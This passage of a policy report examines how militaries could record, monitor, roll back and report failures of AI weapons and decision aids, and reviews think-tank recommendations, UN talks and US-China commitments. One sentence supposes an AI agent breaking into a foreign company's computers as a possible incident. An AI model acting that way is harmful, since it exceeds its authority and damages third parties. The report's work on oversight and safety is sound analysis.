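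| Tests | Realistic, against an enemy who adapts | Similar criteria, with the test office responsible for checking them |
| Incidents | Monitoring for changes that call for new tests | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

The repository would be the most useful addition, because it would let one base learn from another's near miss. The rule on records is harder to apply to a neural network, which has no readable logic to store. The gun could store the picture, the score for each label and the software version, so that engineers could at least rerun the decision.

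Supervision may be difficult too. A drone that loses its radio link cannot receive an order to stop, so the rule needs to state whether a weapon must allow supervision throughout its mission or only while the link works. The committee largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of such weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, although it would forbid AI from deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons.

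The HALO Act (S. 4697), a separate bill before the U.S. Congress on design and safety requirements, defines the Department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI as the version in effect on 1 January 2025. The Department therefore can't change the bill's duties that rely on the plan by rewriting it. The Senate committee's text instead requires weapons to comply with Department policy, which the Department can loosen. A drawback of the HALO Act's approach is that the 2022 plan will become outdated, and Congress would have to pass a new law to replace it.

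Smith (2026) reported the release of the act's final version on 8 December in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. It was still a bill the next day, when Carter (2026) summarised it in *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?*. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives has a section on standards for networked autonomous weapons that protect against small drones. Those standards would suit the base-defence gun once several bases link their guns. Other sections cover a repository for tests, regional test centres and autonomy requirements for drone boats.

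Neither the Senate committee's general rules nor a repository of incidents appears in the headings of the first two titles, on procurement and on research and testing. Negotiators may still have kept them, because rules on policy and organisation often come in later titles. For now they are best treated as proposals.

### The British procedure

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its procedure in *JSP 936* (2024), a directive on dependable AI. It covers AI across defence, including software that only gives advice, which the American directive leaves out. Each main part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams assess the ethical risks of what they build and refer the most serious ones upwards.

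After the inquiry into the Nimrod fire, the British Ministry of Defence set up a Military Aviation Authority and made named officers, called duty holders, personally responsible for the risk to life from flying under their command. A duty holder must keep that risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. If they can't, they must stop the flying or take the matter to a superior.

This responsibility lasts as long as the aircraft fly. An American official who accepts the gun's risk before it enters service may have moved to another job by the time its classifier has changed 12 times. A duty holder for the gun would have to approve each new version, knowing they would be held responsible for a bad one. But naming a duty holder helps only if they have the staff to check the contractor's evidence and the power to switch the gun off.

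### Recording what the gun does

Approval is based on tests, but the first months of service provide far more data. For that data to be usable, the gun has to log what its sensors detected, each label and score, the software version, what the operator's screen showed and what the operator did. All the times should come from one clock, or investigators will not be able to tell whether the operator pressed the button before the gun fired. The recorder should be separate from the gun's software so it keeps working when the software fails. It also needs to be simple enough for commanders to trust, since commanders in 1991 refused to connect recorders to the Patriot.

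By the fault tree's figures, the classifier makes 200 wrong labels for every shooting, or about seven wrong labels a year at one base. If the base saves space by keeping recordings only when the gun fires, it discards the recordings of 199 of every 200 errors, which could have served as warnings.

Radio tags make these warnings easy to count. The tag identifies a drone as friendly, so whenever the classifier labels a tagged drone hostile, the software can record an error without anyone being hurt. Staff at the base can use the count to detect *drift*, a gradual or sudden change in how well the classifier works.

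Suppose the base investigates whenever the classifier mislabels three tagged drones in a week. At the normal rate, 140 flights a week produce 0.14 errors on average. If errors are independent, this rule gives a false alarm about once in 47 years. If a tenth of the drones start carrying the confusing sensor pod, the average rises to seven errors a week, and the base would detect the change in the first week more than 95 percent of the time.

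Smaller changes take longer to notice. If the error rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, one base would take about 30 weeks on average to have three errors in a single week. Twenty bases pooling their records would cover 2,800 flights a week and average 2.8 errors at the normal rate and 14 at the higher one. An alarm set at nine errors a week would go off falsely about once in eight years, but it would catch the rise in the first week about 94 percent of the time. This is a strong reason to collect the guns' records in a common office.

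This method cannot detect two kinds of error. Enemy drones carry no tags, so the base learns that the classifier has missed one only when somebody sees the drone or it explodes. Decision-support software has no equivalent of a tag, so someone has to go back after a strike, find out what was in the building, and compare it with the recommendation. Otherwise the log will contain thousands of accepted recommendations and no errors, whatever the true error rate.

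### Who can stop it

When an alarm goes off, somebody has to decide whether to keep using the gun. The 2023 directive's ethical principles require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour, but the directive does not specify who must do this or when. A project can settle both before the gun enters service, for example as follows.

| Person | May do at once | Who can reverse it |
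|---|---|---|
| Operator | Make the gun wait for approval of each shot | The base commander |
| Base commander | Hold fire, or return to the previous software version | The project office, after finding the cause |
| Project office | Withdraw a version from every base | The official who accepted the gun's risk |

In this arrangement, people with little authority can make the gun more cautious, and only someone more senior can reverse their decision. Aircraft carrier landings follow the same principle. But holding fire can be dangerous, so the operator's first step is to require approval before the gun fires, which keeps some protection.

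Nobody should have to prove that the software is faulty before switching to approval. Suppose that waiting for approval lets through enough extra hostile drones to kill one person every 20 months, or 0.05 a month, and that a faulty classifier would cause 0.5 deaths a month. Switching to approval then saves lives on average whenever the chance of a fault is above 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 10 percent. During heavy raids, waiting for approval would cause more deaths, perhaps ten times as many, and switching would then save no lives on average even if the fault were certain. The commander might instead return to an older version of the software.

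That step, called *rollback*, needs preparation. Staff at the base have to keep the old version ready to install. They also have to practise the change, so that they know before a raid if it takes two hours. The old version must still work with the current camera and data. It may not recognise the enemy's newest drone, and it may lack a fix for a weakness that hackers know about. The contractor should therefore list what each rollback would undo.

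The old version of a general-purpose model may no longer exist, because developers often run these models on their own computers and retire older ones. A military that wants to be able to go back to an earlier version has to secure that right in the contract. The White House seeks related protections in NSPM-11, which calls for contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

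The same clause makes silent updates harder, which helps safety, but it also removes a possible safeguard. If a contractor discovers on a Saturday night that the newest classifier labels ambulances as hostile, it cannot switch off the guns itself. The project office therefore needs someone on duty with the authority to act on the contractor's call.

### Reporting near misses

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. After air traffic control cleared them to approach, the crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airline.

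The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then invited pilots to report near misses. Many pilots did not trust the FAA because it could also punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names before passing on the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

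Three features of this system would suit military AI. Reports go to an organisation that does not control the careers of those who send them, people gain something by reporting, and the lessons reach everyone who uses similar equipment. An operator who stopped the gun with half a second to spare could then describe what was confusing about the screen without fearing a reprimand for being slow. American military aviation already offers similar protection after accidents, when safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality and a separate investigation decides on discipline.

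The chain of command is the right body to suspend a weapon, but it is less suited to collecting reports of near misses, because an operator may hesitate to tell a commander that the commander's new gun nearly shot down a friendly aircraft. A repository like the one in the Senate committee's text would work better if an office outside the operating units ran it. That office could keep the repository classified, since a list of the gun's weaknesses would help an enemy, and still send warnings to every base.

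Aviation's methods do not carry over completely. Pilots usually know when they have had a near miss, but the gun's operator may never learn that the classifier mislabelled a drone and the tag saved it. Those cases have to come from automatic logs. Written reports are still needed for problems that logs don't capture, such as an operator who has stopped reading the second screen because it is always wrong.

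Voluntary reports also cannot show how often something happens. If reports of wrong labels double in a year, the classifier may have become worse, or operators may have become more willing to report. The repository should therefore also record how many flights and engagements took place. It should accept reports about decision-support systems too. Concerns about those systems now tend to surface in other ways. For example, Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* describes a letter in which Democratic lawmakers raised the possibility that weak governance had led to faulty AI-assisted operations.

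A report is useful only if someone fixes the hazard and checks that it is gone. Suppose the contractor retrains the classifier after it mislabels drones with the new pod, and the base sees no wrong labels in the next month. With 600 flights and the old error rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of a month without errors is 0.999^600, or about 55 percent, so a clean month would be more likely than not even if the retraining had done nothing. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 flights without an error to be confident that the rate has fallen. One base would need 150 days to reach that number, while 20 bases pooling their records would need about eight.

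The repair may also remove only one cause. Suppose the new training pictures teach the classifier about that pod, but the base fits a different one next spring. If the project closed the report when it added the pictures, the second pod will look like a new problem. The project could instead keep the report open under the hazard, which is that the gun is free to fire while a friendly aircraft is on its target list. Engineers would then see that this is the second time and may decide that no drone should carry new, untested equipment past the gun.

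## What governments and militaries are advised to do

Four sets of recommendations, published between 2019 and 2026, are for governments and militaries, which can make changes that engineers cannot. The team that builds the base-defence gun can add a tag receiver, but it cannot change the law, reorganise a navy or agree with a rival state on what happens after an accident.

### A safety plan for the US Navy

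In October 2019 CNA, a research centre that works for the US Navy, published a plan for making the Navy's AI safe. The plan argued that the Department of Defense was neglecting safety in favour of ethics. The Department was drafting ethical principles and discussing whether to hire ethicists, but it had taken no comparable steps to prevent civilian deaths, friendly fire or accidental escalation. Safety and ethics need different experts. An ethicist can help decide whether an automated gun may ever fire without approval, but it probably takes an engineer to notice that a command to stop firing lapses while a friendly drone is still in range.

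CNA's plan groups risks by how the Navy can reduce them. Some, such as bias, come from AI technology in general, and the Navy needs help from companies and universities to reduce them. Others come from a particular military use, such as a self-driving boat or a decision aid, and the Navy can study them through experiments, research and new ways of operating. CNA also warned against both trusting AI too much and refusing to use it.

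There is no clear public evidence that the Navy carried out the plan. The Navy was still discovering some of these risks by accident in 2025, when a drone boat capsized its towboat, although that happened during a test.

### Advice for leaders who rely on AI

A 2023 CSET brief by Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim examines how political and military leaders use AI to understand a crisis. Leaders want AI to reduce their uncertainty about the enemy, but they must also consider whether the AI is wrong. If a government discovers during a crisis that someone has tampered with its missile-warning software, its leaders may fear that they will soon lose their weapons and deliberately attack while they still can. An ordinary fault mistaken for tampering could have the same effect.

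Besides limiting AI to narrow questions, CSET advises militaries to consider keeping it out of some decisions altogether. The software they do use should have safeguards that detect tampering and behaviour that nobody designed. Senior decision-makers should take part in developing and testing it, so that they learn to recognise its failures. A general who has watched a program label a school as a barracks, for example, is more likely to ask how old the satellite image is. The sessions need to include such failures because seeing only polished demonstrations may make decision-makers overconfident.

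The argument relies on scenarios of how a crisis might escalate. They show what could go wrong, but not how often it would.

### Principles for every state

GC REAIM, the commission behind "responsibility by design", addresses all states and armed forces, as well as the companies that supply them. Its 2025 report starts from three principles. Military AI must comply with international law. Developers must follow a structured process of design and testing that keeps people responsible for critical decisions. Institutions must give those people the training and tools to decide well. Five core recommendations follow:

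- Build law and ethical principles into military AI from the start.
- Agree, in a legally binding form, that humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons.
- Adopt national policies on human responsibility, training and testing that cover a system's whole life.
- Set up a permanent dialogue between states, companies and civil society.
- Create a network of experts to help states that know less about the technology.

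The more detailed advice covers a system's whole life. It includes keeping records of design decisions, software changes and human interventions, and reporting malfunctions. It also includes deciding early what would make a system unfit for use, so that militaries know when to retire it. The Commission recommends giving operators a secure channel for reporting faults, but would put it inside the chain of command, where they may fear reprisals.

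The Commission asks for enough testing that leaders can trust an AI system as much as a comparable system without AI, which is the closest it comes to setting a failure rate. This could become a usable standard. For example, if crews with ordinary guns shoot at one friendly drone in 5,000, an AI gun would need about 15,000 trials without such a mistake to show that it is at least as safe.

The members include Kenneth Payne, who ran the nuclear war games with language models, and Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the West Point experiment. Even so, the recommendations draw mostly on consultations and expert papers, and there are few measurements of how well the proposed safeguards work.

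### A legal minimum of five seconds

In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive weapons that must fire immediately would be exempt.

The number comes partly from a laboratory study of how long people need to understand a traffic situation in automated driving. As ARI summarises the research, people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the situation, and their understanding improves until about seven seconds. But drivers already know what roads look like, whereas an operator may be looking at a kind of drone that nobody on the base has seen before.

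By the paper's own reasoning, its five-second minimum is too short. It argues that when an operator has ten seconds or less, manual and automatic modes are no longer meaningfully different, because nobody can assess and override a recommendation that quickly. ARI accepts that the minimum would not guarantee real oversight, but says training and better screens cannot work without it.

The main military evidence cited for a minimum delay before firing is the Patriot's record in 2003. After a Patriot shot down a British Tornado, the Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. An officer later ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare them, and the system automatically fired and destroyed a second friendly aircraft. A delay would have helped only if the crew had known that a countdown was running. In the Tornado case, the operator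 had less than ten seconds according to ARI and about a minute according to Ding, and on either account a five-second minimum might have changed nothing.

The base-defence gun would barely meet the minimum against a slow drone and would fail it against a fast one, but it would probably be exempt anyway. The rule would matter more for weapons that hunt vehicles, where a few seconds seldom decide a battle. Its most useful effect may be that a military would have to justify removing the person, instead of having to justify keeping one.

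ARI also wants suppliers to prove that their AI is reliable before they win a contract. Each system would come with a "model card" listing its training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. Maven's image recognition was trained on images of the Middle East and Afghanistan, and was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine until its developers added new images. Analysts could have learned of this limitation from a model card. But certification would have to happen in stages, because some evidence, such as tests of a finished gun, is not available until a contract has paid for the work.

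### Where the recommendations agree and conflict

| | CNA (2019) | CSET (2023) | GC REAIM (2025) | ARI (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should act | US Navy | US leaders and militaries | All states, militaries and suppliers | US Congress |
| Principles or binding rules | A plan of action | Requirements for each mission | Principles, plus binding agreements between states | Binding law with a number |
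| Decision-support software | Covered | The main subject | Covered | Covered by certification, but not by the five seconds |
| General-purpose models in targeting | Written before they were in use | No specific rule, but some decisions might exclude all AI | Allowed, with safeguards | Allowed, with certification |
| Main evidence | Risk analysis and examples | Crisis scenarios | Consultations and expert papers | Patriot accidents and laboratory studies |

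All four papers advise militaries to address the risks before a system is in use, and none advises them to give up AI. They differ most on how specific the rules should be. A principle can cover systems that nobody has invented yet, but almost any military can claim to follow it. A numerical requirement, such as five seconds, is easier to check, but contractors may do no more than meet it. A law could avoid both problems by requiring each project to publish its own numbers in advance or show them to Congress.

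The sharpest disagreement over general-purpose models is with other groups. The AI Now Institute's proposed moratorium and Eckersley's advice would both keep such models away from targeting. The case for excluding them depends on whether testers can show that a model is reliable enough for a particular targeting task. Testers can probably show this for a narrow task, such as summarising informants' reports, but not for an open-ended request such as "find me targets", so exclusion is easier to defend there.

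Governments have adopted little of this advice in full.

| Recommendation | Has a government adopted it? |
|---|---|
| Safety plan for naval AI (CNA) | No clear public evidence |
| Requirements for each mission (CSET) | Partly: US rules require realistic tests of autonomous weapons but set no numbers |
| Senior leaders in testing (CSET) | Partly: senior US officials review some weapons but need not attend tests |
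| No AI in some decisions (CSET) | Only as pledges about nuclear launch |
| Policies for a system's whole life (GC REAIM) | Largely, in Britain, whose rules also cover software that only advises |
| Permanent dialogue and expert network (GC REAIM) | Summits take place, but there appears to be no permanent body |
| Binding agreement on AI incidents (GC REAIM) | No, though the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel |
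| Five-second minimum (ARI) | No |
| Certification before a contract (ARI) | No |

The closest American step to certification is in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which includes a standard framework for assessing models, according to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). This is useful, but it falls short of requiring suppliers to pass the assessment before they get a contract.

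### Summits and the 2023 declaration

The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. GC REAIM records that 58 states endorsed the summit's Call to Action, and that 63 endorsed a more practical Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024. The United States endorsed both texts, while China endorsed only the first. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, Reuters counted 35 signatories among 85 countries. Neither the United States nor China signed, and none of the texts from the three summits is binding.

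The United States used the first summit to launch its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to test systems throughout their life cycles, train users to understand the systems' limits, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024.

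The declaration's current standing is unclear. In September 2025, GC REAIM still listed it among the efforts its own work built on, and the United States does not appear to have withdrawn. But the Department of Defense now considers moving too slowly the greater risk, and the United States did not join the 2026 summit text. The declaration probably has little influence on American decisions today, though it may still help smaller states that want a ready-made list of commitments for their own policies.

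### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block the rest. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favor of binding rules by the halfway point of a review conference in Geneva in November 2026.

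At UN talks on AI weapons, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). States instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its legal status. Experts will continue drafting the text until 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). The Singaporean broadcaster CNA attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

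Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the UN talks without the states that object, as the opponents of landmines did in 1997. It would bind only the states that joined, and the largest producers would probably stay out. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover software that recommends targets to a person, which many more officers use. An earlier draft from the UN talks, which GC REAIM cites, calls for "context-appropriate human judgment & control", a phrase as vague as the American one about appropriate levels of judgement.

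### Pledges on nuclear launch

States have come closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. GC REAIM lists France, China, Russia, Britain and the United States as having committed in some form to human control over their use. The list leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. France, Britain and the United States made their commitment in a joint paper in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the principle in November 2024. The Commission wants a legally binding commitment, which does not yet exist.

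These pledges cover the decision to launch, but not necessarily the information behind it. AI is entering the systems that detect attacks, give warning and support decisions, according to the foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. If an American president had ordered retaliation during the false alert of 1979, the result would have been a catastrophic accident even though a human had made the decision, as the pledges require. A promise never to launch on a warning that independent sensors have not confirmed would address this danger more directly, but it would be harder to obtain, because a government that fears losing its missiles in a first strike may not want to promise to wait.

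### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. Some of the resulting commitments appear in documents from both governments, and others only in one side's account.

| Commitment | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (September) | Written statements from both governments |
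| A channel for AI incidents (September) | Written statements from both governments |
| Some "joint guardrails" (November) | Trump's remarks, without details |
| AI "always under human control" (November) | China's account of the talks |
| Humans always involved in military decisions made with AI (November) | Remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September statements, which match closely except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The quoted passages do not define an incident or mention weapons, so the channel might be meant as much for an AI agent that breaks into a foreign company's computers as for a gun that fires by mistake. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work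 on military crisis communications, which may matter more for weapons. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

The November statements are weaker still. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) describes Trump's remarks and the Chinese account. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports Bessent's claim, which did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither government can hold the other to a statement that only the US treasury secretary has repeated, though the leaders may well have said it to each other.

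### How an incident channel would work

Suppose the US Navy puts the base-defence gun on a ship, and it shoots down a Chinese surveillance drone by mistake. Neither government appears to have published a procedure for such a case, but a working channel would need steps like these:

1. The crew stops the gun and tells headquarters that nobody ordered the shot.
2. An American duty officer calls a Chinese one and gives the time, the place and the weapon involved.
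3. The Chinese officer confirms the message and passes it to commanders nearby, who hold back while they check it.
4. The Americans switch off other guns running the same software and tell the Chinese which ships to watch.
5. Over the following days, the two sides exchange evidence and discuss compensation.

A call between governments takes minutes at best, so it helps only if retaliation also waits for a human decision. The other side also has to answer. In February 2023, China declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly and colleagues argue that the two countries need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis, and regular test calls would at least show whether anyone answers.

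The main doubt is that China may not believe the shot was an accident. A government that attacked on purpose could send the same apology to gain time. Suppose Chinese officials initially put the chance of an accident at 70 percent, and expect the United States to apologise after 95 percent of accidents and 80 percent of deliberate attacks. An apology then raises their estimate only to 73 percent (0.7 × 0.95 ÷ (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8)).

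Actions that a deliberate attacker would be reluctant to take are more convincing evidence of an accident. If the United States would switch off its guns and share the recordings after 80 percent of accidents but only 10 percent of deliberate attacks, doing so raises the estimated chance of an accident from about 70 percent to 95 percent. The gun's separate recorder is therefore useful in diplomacy as well as in engineering. But recordings can reveal a weapon's weaknesses, and a suspicious rival may think they are fake. Repeated accidents also make the explanation harder to believe. If officials start from a 30 percent chance because this is the third such accident in a month, the same actions raise it only to 77 percent.

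States can rely less on each other's word if they agree on rules in advance. GC REAIM proposes a binding AI incidents agreement and points to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for how American and Soviet ships and aircraft should behave near each other. The Commission says that agreement greatly reduced the risk of unintended clashes, and that it succeeded because it focused narrowly on accidents that could have led to a war neither side wanted. A modern version might set minimum distances for drone boats and require them to show when they are under automatic control. Each side could check the other's compliance by watching its boats, without inspecting their software.

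### What practitioners think

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 national security professionals for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, between April and July 2026. Of them, 87 percent were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Their biggest worry about military AI was that it would speed up decisions beyond human commanders' control; 62 percent ranked this among their top three risks.

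| Position | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not start military action that could escalate between states | 70% |
| The United States should seek arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons | 61% |
| AI must not use lethal force without human authorisation | 56% |
| AI will raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China | 54% |

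Support for human control falls as the weapon becomes less destructive, and 56 percent is hardly a consensus on autonomous weapons. Respondents had the most faith in testing as a way to prevent catastrophes, though the report gives the share who rated it effective as 79 percent in one place and 74 percent in another. Only 44 percent rated international coordination effective, although a majority wanted arms control. Many may think agreements are worth seeking but unlikely to be enough. In written answers, some complained that the government cannot test AI systems independently.

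The survey does not show what American officials in general think. The researchers recruited people through their own networks and asked some of them to suggest others, so the sample may contain too many people who already worry about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which called for binding rules at the UN talks, supported the project. Of the 350 people invited, 239 did not complete the survey. Support for arms control among all 350 could range from about 19 percent, if everyone who did not complete it was opposed, to about 88 percent, if they were all in favour. Every respondent was based in the United States, so the results do not show whether Chinese officers would believe an American apology.
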